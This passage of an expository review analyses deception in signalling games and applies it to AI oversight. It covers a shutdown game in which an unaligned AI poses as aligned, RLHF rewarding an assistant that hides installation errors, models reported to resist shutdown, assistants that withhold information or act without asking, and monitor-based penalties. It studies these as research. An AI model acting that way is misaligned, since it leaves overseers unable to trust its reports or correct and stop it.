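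Sobel discusses an advertisement claiming that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The US Federal Trade Commission argued that the claim was misleading, though not literally false. In the study behind the claim, half of the children showed no improvement and only about one in ten improved significantly. In Sobel's terms, the damage was that customers bought too much cereal.

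His pairing also helps explain why measures of accuracy can disagree. The hostile witness who says "south" about an object in the north makes north more probable than it was before, but makes south more probable than north. A gambler who splits a stake between the four directions in proportion to their probabilities now has more money on north, while a walker who can go in only one direction goes south, which is the wrong way.

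If the signaller and the target always have the same payoffs, no message sent in equilibrium is damaging (Proposition 9). The signaller knows the state and chooses the message with the highest payoff for itself, which is also the best message for the target. The target may still learn nothing. If the signaller always sends the same message and the target ignores it, that message isn't damaging, but the target may do much worse than if they communicated.

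The proposition also assumes that the signaller knows the state. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken call wants the right decision as much as the official who relies on him. His call is damaging when judged by the true state, because the opposite call would have led to a better decision, but he could not have known that the linesman was wrong.

### Losing sometimes and gaining on average

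A target can be right to listen even when it knows that some messages will damage it. The department head with a bias of 0.05 can credibly make three reports, divided at 0.133 and 0.467, and the target responds with budgets of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

Suppose the right budget is 0.5. The head truthfully reports that it is above 0.467, and the target chooses 0.733, which is 0.233 too high. If the head had falsely reported the middle interval, the target would have chosen 0.3, which is only 0.2 too low. The true report is therefore damaging, although it isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition.

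The same thing happens whenever the right budget is just above a cut, between 0.133 and 0.183 or between 0.467 and 0.517, so the head's report is damaging one time in ten. The target can avoid this only by ignoring the head and always choosing 0.5, which raises its average squared error from 0.016 to 0.083. Sobel points out that, in games of this kind generally, the target knows some reports will lead it to a worse decision but still prefers the equilibrium with informative reports.

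Sobel notes that large penalties for deception can benefit the target by forcing the signaller to reveal everything, and may benefit the signaller too. But this depends on which equilibrium the penalties lead to. If the signaller responds by saying nothing informative, both sides may be worse off. Where disclosure is expensive, a strict rule could also harm both sides by driving firms out of business.

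### Deception for the target's own good

Sobel allows for deception that benefits the target. A doctor might hide the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare the patient pain, or someone might deceive a friend to stop them from doing something self-destructive.

The doctor's case violates an assumption of Lemma 1 because the knowledge itself hurts the patient. Suppose a patient has a fatal illness with probability 0.3 and must decide whether to put their affairs in order now. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A patient who knows nothing more does best to wait, and gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. An informed patient always decides correctly and gets 1. But if knowing they will die lowers the patient's payoff by c, the informed patient's average is 1 − 0.3c, which is below 0.4 when c > 2.

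Even then, the doctor can't help by keeping quiet only when the news is bad. A patient who knew the doctor did this would infer the diagnosis from the silence. To hide bad news, the doctor would have to withhold good news too, which would leave healthy patients worried.

The benefit also depends on how dread grows with the probability of death. If every extra percentage point were equally distressing, the doctor couldn't reduce the average distress of patients who understood the policy. Their average estimate would be 0.3 however much the doctor told them, so information would only move distress from some patients to others. Withholding the truth reduces overall distress only if certainty of death is disproportionately painful.

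The friend's case raises a different problem, because the theorem measures the target's loss by the payoff the target acts on. In the nuclear game, withholding the report when the chance of a warning is 0.3 lowers the human's average payoff from 1 to 0.4. A person who thinks retaliation never does the human any good would not count this as a loss. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, since it takes the human's payoff as given.

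The theorem also assumes that the target responds well to what it learns. Suppose the human in the nuclear game panicked and launched after reading any report, even one that predicted no attack. By the human's own standards, withholding the reports would then raise the average payoff from −0.4 to 0.4. Sobel mentions a related case in which a person might want to deceive their future self because the two have different preferences.

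### When another player reacts

Lemma 1 keeps everyone else's policy fixed, but other players may act differently once they know that someone is better informed. Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two firms that make the same product. Suppose that production is free and that the price is 12 minus the total output. If both firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first makes 6 units, and the second's best response is to make 3, which earns it only 9. The second firm would like to threaten to make 4 units regardless, but carrying out the threat after seeing the 6 units would lower its own profit.

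In *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (1997), Bassan, Gossner and colleagues showed that information can have almost any combination of effects on two players. It can benefit both players, only the one who receives it or only the one who doesn't, and it can harm both. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identified a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. In these games, one possible combination of payoffs is best for all the players at once.

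Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give two games in which a truthful AI adviser makes the player it is trying to help worse off. In the first, a fact is equally likely to be A or B. A defender can guess which it is or decline to guess, while an attacker chooses between L and R. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
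|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a guess is wrong half the time, so the defender declines. The attacker then does best by playing R, and the defender gets 3.

Now suppose an AI knows the fact, wants the defender to do well and can advise them privately. A correct guess is worth 1 more to the defender than declining, whatever the attacker does, so the AI always tells them the truth. The attacker expects this and plays L, and the defender gets 2.

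If the attacker kept playing R, the advice would raise the defender's payoff from 3 to 4, in line with Lemma 1. The attacker's switch to L then lowers it by 2. The attacker only has to know that the AI is there, and doesn't learn the fact or see the advice. The AI can't solve the problem by promising to stay silent, because if the attacker believed the promise and played R, the AI would do better to break it.

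Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that examples of harmful information are misleading because they compare equilibria of two different games. He places both situations inside a larger game and shows that, in it, having better information can't make a player worse off at equilibrium. In this example, suppose some defenders have an AI adviser and others don't, and the attacker can't tell which. If fewer than half have one, the attacker plays R, and defenders get 4 with advice and 3 without. If more than half have one, the attacker plays L, and defenders get 2 with advice and 1 without. In either case, a defender with an adviser does better than one without, but all defenders do worse when advisers are common.

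In the second game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can publicly prove which. The attacker then chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. The defender's payoff is again listed first.

| | Defender is strong | Defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker makes a major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Attacker makes a minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Attacker doesn't attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

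Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. It therefore makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether strong or weak.

With the AI, a strong defender can do better, because the attacker will leave it alone if the AI proves that the defender is strong. The AI therefore discloses strength whenever it can. If the AI says nothing, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and makes a major attack. Strong defenders get 3 and weak ones get −10, for an average of −3.5. The AI can't help a weak defender, because the attacker makes a major attack whether the AI discloses the weakness or stays silent.

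None of the AI's messages damages the defender in Sobel's sense, because no other message would have given the defender a higher payoff in either state. But the target here is the attacker, who receives the AI's signals. In line with Theorem 2, the truth is best for the attacker, whose average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2.5, while the defender is worse off because the attacker is better informed.

The defender would be safer if nobody could check what the AI said. The AI would then want to call every defender strong, so the attacker would have no reason to believe it, and a minor attack would again give the defender a payoff of 2. Mattsson and colleagues point out that a commitment to say nothing informative would also restore the original payoffs in both games. These advisers would like to commit to withholding the truth, unlike the AI in the shutdown game, which at some priors would like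 to commit to telling it.

When the two players' interests are directly opposed, incomplete public disclosure can also help the defender more than full disclosure. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states. In two of them, the defender wins by choosing correctly, whatever the attacker does. In the other two, only the attacker's choice matters. If nobody knows the state, each side wins half the time. If the AI always announces the state, the defender always wins in the first two states and always loses in the others, so it still wins half the time. But if the AI identifies the state only in the first two, and sends the same message in both of the others, the attacker has to guess in those, and the defender wins three quarters of the time.

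## What the definitions imply about AI systems and their overseers

Ward and colleagues define an incentive to deceive relative to a game and one of its equilibria. Whether an AI system trained in such a game would mislead its overseers also depends on whether training produces the policy that the game rewards.

### From an incentive to a learned policy

Suppose a developer trains the AI in the shutdown game by trial and error, using the AI's payoffs as its reward. If the humans it meets in training run every AI that helps and shut down every AI that refuses, an unaligned AI gets −9 for refusing and 9 for helping. Once it tries helping, training makes helping more likely. But if the humans leave every AI running, an unaligned AI gets 11 for refusing and 9 for helping, so training reinforces refusal. The AI therefore learns to pass as aligned only if the humans in training shut down AIs that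 refuse, and only if it tries helping often enough for the reward to have an effect.

The game also assumes that the AI prefers to stay on. Developers have little reason to reward this directly, but the preference could arise from other goals, because a system that is off can't finish its task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting the next task would cause them to be shut down. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes prevented the shutdown and carried on working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which models should normally put ahead of a user's requests. This is some evidence for the payoff that the game assumes,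 but not for signalling, because these models blocked the shutdown directly and didn't avoid it by appearing aligned.

Training has produced deceptive policies in very small games. Ward and colleagues cite an early case from 2017, in which negotiating agents learned to deceive by playing against each other, without being designed to. The 2023 paper *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* tested this in two games, keeping the target's policy fixed while the signaller learned by trial and error. One was the game in which a strong or weak signaller can defend or retreat. In the other, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and makes a report to the target, which then bets on what the number is. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the number is 2). The target still does best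 to follow the reports, because most of them are true. Without any safeguard, the signaller learned the deceptive policy.

The researchers then compared two safeguards, path-specific objectives and shielding. Path-specific objectives remove the signaller's influence over the target during training. This made the signaller honest in the first game, where it still had a preference about its own action. In the betting game the signaller learned nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the bet. Shielding starts with a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better one only after checking every possible situation for deception. With shielding, the signaller learned the best honest policy in both games.

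These games are so small that the researchers could work out the best policies without training. The signaller has only four deterministic policies in the first game and 3⁶ = 729 in the second, where it can make any of three reports in each of six situations. A language model has vastly more, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether it would find a deceptive policy that benefits it. The researchers also expected that checking every situation might become intractable in larger problems.

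### Feedback from people who see part of the work

In the shutdown game, the human knows the AI's policy, but the AI's goal differs from the human's. Training a system only to do what people approve of can also reward misleading behaviour if those people can't see everything the system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs, the developer fits a scoring model to their choices, and training favours behaviour with high scores.

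Lang and colleagues assume that the more two outputs differ in value, the more likely people are to choose the better one. With enough comparisons, a developer can then infer the values from the choices. But people who see only part of the work choose according to how good it looks. Let J(π) be the true average value of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average value judged from what people see. Training on people's choices maximises J_obs.

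In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the human sees only a log. Here is a version with simpler numbers. The installation works half the time, and is then worth 4. A failure is worth −2 if the log shows the error, and −3 if the assistant hides it, because a hidden failure is harder to fix. The log is empty after a hidden failure, but also when the assistant didn't try to install anything, which is worth 0. Suppose the human sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The human then expects a value of 0.2 × −3 = −0.6.

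| Assistant's policy | True average value, J | Value as judged by the human, J_obs | Evaluation error, J_obs − J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Training on this human's judgments favours hiding errors. It would stop doing so if the human put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

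A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error makes up for its lower value. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this as an inequality, which they credit to Lang and colleagues. Let π* be the policy with the highest true value, π_obs the policy that looks best, and Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) the evaluation error.

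1. Since π_obs looks best, J_obs(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π*).
2. Writing each side as true value plus error gives J(π_obs) + Δ(π_obs) ≥ J(π*) + Δ(π*).
3. Rearranging gives Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs).

The left side is how much more the evaluation overestimates π_obs than π*, and the right side is the loss in true value. In the example, these are 1.2 and 0.5.

The error in the evaluation is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the evaluation can become more flattering only if people overestimate the AI's work more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation" if the policy also looks better than the best policy, π*, and the second "overjustification" if the policy is also truly worse than π*. They prove that when the best-looking policy differs from π*, and what people see is fully determined by what happens, the best-looking policy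 shows at least one of these faults.

Overjustification means giving people accurate information that is worth less to them than what they give up for it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In their second software example, successful installations leave no trace in the log unless the assistant chooses a long, detailed log, which the human dislikes. Suppose a success with an empty log is worth 4, a success with a detailed log is worth 3, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the human thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or that nothing happened, a success with an empty log looks worth only 2, so training favours the detailed log. If the human is confident enough that an empty log means success, training instead favours doing nothing, because real installations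 sometimes fail and log an error, while doing nothing always leaves the log empty.

These problems would disappear if the human knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about it. If an assistant always installs and hides errors, an empty log can only mean a hidden failure, so the human would value that log at −3 and the policy at its true 0.5. Lang and colleagues point out that such a human could give correct feedback on a policy without seeing any of its results, but they consider this case unrealistic.

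Developers could instead try to model what people can't see and correct the scores accordingly. But different sets of values can lead to the same choices. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The human's choices therefore show only the average value they place on these two outcomes, which is consistent with them greatly preferring successes with errors suppressed. Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated human in four versions of their examples. Standard training never found the truly best policy, while training with the correction found it in three. They attributed one of those three results to luck, because the choices weren't enough to determine what the human valued.

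### Hiding information from someone with the same goals

An AI with exactly the human's goals would have no reason to exploit these errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that reverses the one with hidden errors. An assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares the human's payoff therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

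Yet Emmons and colleagues also found three reasons for such an assistant to hide information. One is that it knows something it can't say. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only some will work with the user's other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can remove versions from the list but can't add comments. The best policy is to remove the versions that won't work, so that any choice the user makes is a good one.

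Each removal hides something from the user, but the policy as a whole is informative because the shortened list shows exactly which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't make the human's observations less informative. If the assistant can send messages without limit or penalty, it doesn't need to hide anything in individual actions either. Ward and colleagues' definition also applies to whole policies, and the filtered list is truthful by their standard because a user who could see which versions were compatible would do no better than one given the list.

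The second reason an assistant might give a user a false belief is to find out what she wants. In another example, a user chooses between two computers on a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about which company made its CPUs. The assistant will later have to choose between the two kinds for her, but doesn't know which she prefers. If both machines on offer are built for CPUs, her choice will reveal only which CPU maker she prefers, so the assistant makes one look like a GPU machine and watches what she picks. This misleads her about the machine, even though the assistant's only aim is to serve her better later.

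She could avoid this with a code, such as picking the first machine if she prefers GPUs, but she and the assistant would have to agree on it beforehand. If they can message each other freely, the assistant doesn't need the trick. Emmons and colleagues are concerned with assistants that make so many decisions that asking about each one would be tedious.

The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show either a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which shows only which setting is better. The user chooses the better setting with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better it appears to be. With the summary, the right setting appears to be worth 4, and the user picks it 98% of the time. With the manual, the user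 almost always picks the right setting when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The user gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant withholds the manual.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. The user saw one feature of each product, and the assistant saw the other feature of some of them. The assistant could hide products' features from the user but couldn't recommend a product. When the assistant had no private information, hiding features only lowered the user's average payoff. The best number of features to hide rose with how much the assistant knew that the user didn't. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product's features, in effect choosing for the user.

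They call all of this "interference" rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still assign the correct probabilities, however uncertain the human becomes. Ward and colleagues would reject this reasoning, because the human in the shutdown game also assigns the correct probabilities when every AI helps, and the AI still has an incentive to deceive.

### An AI that acts without asking

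Shared goals don't guarantee that an AI will let people stop it, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied the "off-switch game" and showed that an AI unsure of what a human wants does best to let the human decide whether it should act, assuming the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption about knowledge. In one of its examples, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for deleting the files is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values for both of them, and not running it is worth 0.

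| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human says no. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the human says yes. The average over all cases is 1. Under the best pair of policies, the AI runs old code without asking and asks about new code, and the human says yes only on version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

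The AI isn't deceiving the human about the code, because a human who gets a question knows that the code is new, and seeing it would change nothing. But the human loses the chance to stop the old code from running on version 2.0, where it does slight harm. Ward and colleagues' definition concerns whether the human decides as if informed, so a policy can satisfy it while leaving fewer decisions to the human. If the AI could say which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2.

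Garber and colleagues found examples where giving the human more information makes the AI ask less often, although the AI can always ask without any loss if the human knows everything it knows. The AI may also ask less often when it gets less information or more ways to send messages. In one case, allowing it a single extra message takes it from always asking to almost never asking. More information or communication never lowers the best average payoff, but the best policies may then leave fewer decisions to the human.

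### When the human is the signaller

In the game that Benavoli and colleagues study, the human is the signaller and the AI is the target. The human reports preferences between options, and the AI uses the reports to work out what would be best for the human, whose payoff it maximises. A false report would only lead the AI to serve the human less well, so the human never has an incentive to deceive. This result doesn't show that an AI signalling to a human would have no incentive to deceive.

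This result doesn't show whether an AI would be honest with its overseers. For that, we would need a human who maximised the AI's payoff, and the human in the shutdown game doesn't. If the AI and the human have the same payoffs, the argument applies in both directions, but only if the AI can say what it knows and the human responds well. The assistant with the list of versions can't say what it knows, and the user with the manual doesn't respond well.

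The result has an exception even for human signallers. A person who is about to choose the worse of two options by mistake, and who knows in advance which one they will favour, may prefer to send a report that makes the AI favour it too. Benavoli and colleagues expect that this wouldn't benefit the person over repeated interactions, but leave the proof to later work.

### Language models in conversation

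*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures how far language models mislead a listener in conversation. The researchers tested eight models on four tasks. In one, a model plays a seller who has to persuade a buyer to come and see a house. The seller knows the truth about five features of the house. The buyer, played by another model, starts out knowing none of them and isn't told to be suspicious. After each seller message, a model estimates what the buyer now believes about each feature. The measure, "belief misalignment", is the gap between these beliefs and the truth. It agreed with people's judgments of deception better than the existing measures the researchers tried, such as counting false statements.

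The models were deceptive in about 26% of their turns without any instruction to deceive. Instructions to deceive raised deceptiveness by as much as 31%. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were deceptive 43% of the time on average. This is consistent with Lang and colleagues' analysis but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment compared finished models and didn't vary how much the people giving feedback could see. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama 3.1. All were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

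The listener's trust also affects the results. In the formal model, the listener assigns a fixed high probability to anything the seller states. A real buyer expects sellers to exaggerate and may discount a claim that a house is spacious. The target in Ward and colleagues' games would discount it by exactly the right amount. The experiment therefore measures how much a model would mislead someone who trusted it, which may differ from how much it misleads people who have learned what to expect. For overseers of a new system, the measure based on a trusting listener may be more useful.

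The tasks gave the seller a reason to mislead. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a model on whole conversations with a reward for keeping the listener's beliefs accurate, which reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions. The experiment can't show whether the trained model would also be more honest about facts that the reward didn't cover.

### Penalties for verified deception

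Li and colleagues look for a way to reward honesty without knowing the relevant facts in advance. They add a monitor and a verifier to training. The AI does a task and gets a reward based on the part of its work that the evaluator sees. The monitor then reads the full record and writes a critique that either points out a deception or states that there is none. The verifier checks the critique against the record and gives the monitor c points for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly finding none and −c for anything else. The AI loses λ points for every point the monitor gets.

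How large must the penalty be? Li and colleagues assume that one of the truly best policies, π*, is honest. A dishonest policy π then appears better than π* by

J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*) = [J(π) − J(π*)] + [Δ(π) − Δ(π*)].

No policy has a higher true value than π*, so the first bracket can't be positive, and the apparent advantage is at most Δ(π) − Δ(π*), the gain from evaluation error. If the expected penalty exceeds this gain for every dishonest policy, and the verifier makes no mistakes, then the AI is honest and the monitor is accurate in every equilibrium that Li and colleagues consider.

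In the software example, hiding errors gains 1.2 from evaluation error. An error occurs half the time, so if the monitor reports every hidden error, a penalty above 2.4 for each one meets the condition. But a penalty just over 1.4 would be enough, because hiding errors looks only 0.7 better than showing them. If the monitor caught half of the hidden errors, the penalty would have to double.

Real verifiers make mistakes, including the one Li and colleagues use, which combines a language model with some automatic checks. When the AI has been honest, a correct critique should score 0 and a false accusation −c. If the verifier's average error on any critique is less than c/2, the correct critique still scores higher, so the monitor has a reason to be accurate. The penalties, after allowing for these errors, must also outweigh the gain from deception.

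They tried the method with three small language models, Gemma3-4B and two versions of Qwen3, on role-playing, question answering with search, and online shopping. It did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-playing. The models also completed 15.3% more search tasks and 39.8% more shopping tasks without deception. The improvements persisted when the monitor was weaker than the AI it monitored, which matters if people are to oversee systems more capable than the tools they use to check them.

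The method relies on the record containing evidence of deception, so it suits cases where an assistant says it has finished a task and the record shows otherwise. In the shutdown game, however, an unaligned AI does help, and the record shows that it helped. The human would shut the AI down if they knew it was unaligned, but the monitor would have nothing to report unless something else in the record revealed this.

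### Overseers who don't know the policy

Ward and colleagues assume that the target knows the signaller's policy, so a policy that misleads real people can count as truthful, as with the reversed code. Suppose the human in the software example can pay 1 for a repair that saves 3 if there was a hidden failure. After an empty log, a human who puts the probability of a hidden failure at 20% expects the repair to save only 0.6, and so doesn't make it. If the assistant always installs and hides errors, an empty log always means a failure, and a human who knew this would always make the repair. The policy is therefore truthful under the definition, although a human who doesn't know the policy makes the wrong decision after every failure.

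A human can have accurate beliefs without knowing the AI's exact policy. Emmons and colleagues show that starting with well-calibrated probabilities for the policies the AI might have is enough, though such probabilities are hard to form for a new kind of system.

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the AI's choice to ask reveals, and decides as if the AI weren't there. They cite experiments suggesting that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead about what others will do. With this kind of human, more information can lower the average payoff, so an AI that shares the human's goals may have a reason to keep them less informed. In one of their examples, the AI also asks less often when the human knows more. It can't be doing this to send a message, because the human would ignore it.

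If real overseers act differently once they see the missing fact, the AI's policy isn't necessarily to blame. One test is to tell them the policy but not the fact. The human in the software example would then start making repairs, so their original problem was not knowing how the assistant behaved. A human in the shutdown game who learned that every AI helps still couldn't tell which ones were aligned. Explaining the system to its overseers would therefore help in the software example, but the shutdown game requires a change in the AI's behaviour or another source of information.

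### Many equilibria

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that games with private information often have many equilibria. Their definition doesn't predict which one training will reach, or whether it will reach any. In the shutdown game, an AI may learn always to help if it is trained with people who trust helpful AIs, or always to refuse if it is trained with people who think help is a sign of misalignment.

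The results about shared goals have a similar limitation. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies avoids interference at the level of the whole policy, but it may require the human to follow an unnatural code. Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, since under their conditions the AI is honest at every allowed equilibrium. They also exclude empty threats by requiring the monitor to choose its best critique for any possible record, even one that never occurs at the equilibrium. But this guarantee applies to finite games, and exact solutions are infeasible when the critiques can be any text. In practice, they update the monitor faster than the AI so that it can adapt as the AI's behaviour changes. Their proof that this process converges uses standard assumptions that training a real language model may not meet.

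### Facts that nobody listed

Ward and colleagues define deception with respect to a particular fact, but a conversation has no fixed list of facts to be truthful about. Abdulhai and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the seller five features to talk about, each of which the house either has or lacks. If the house also had a damp cellar that wasn't on the list, a seller could describe all five features accurately, not mention the cellar and still get a perfect score.

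Li and colleagues object that such lists don't carry over to open-ended tasks, so their monitor writes its critiques in ordinary language. This removes the need for a list, but someone still has to decide what counts as a deception. The monitor could in principle flag any omission, and an AI that had to report everything in the record would overwhelm its overseers with detail.

Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features of a situation that affect how people value the outcome, since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment. Overseers could start from the decisions they must make, such as whether to approve a piece of work or deploy a system, and ask which facts would change those decisions. This works only for facts the overseers can think of. An AI that knows more than they do may know of other relevant facts, and they would have to rely on it to report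 them.
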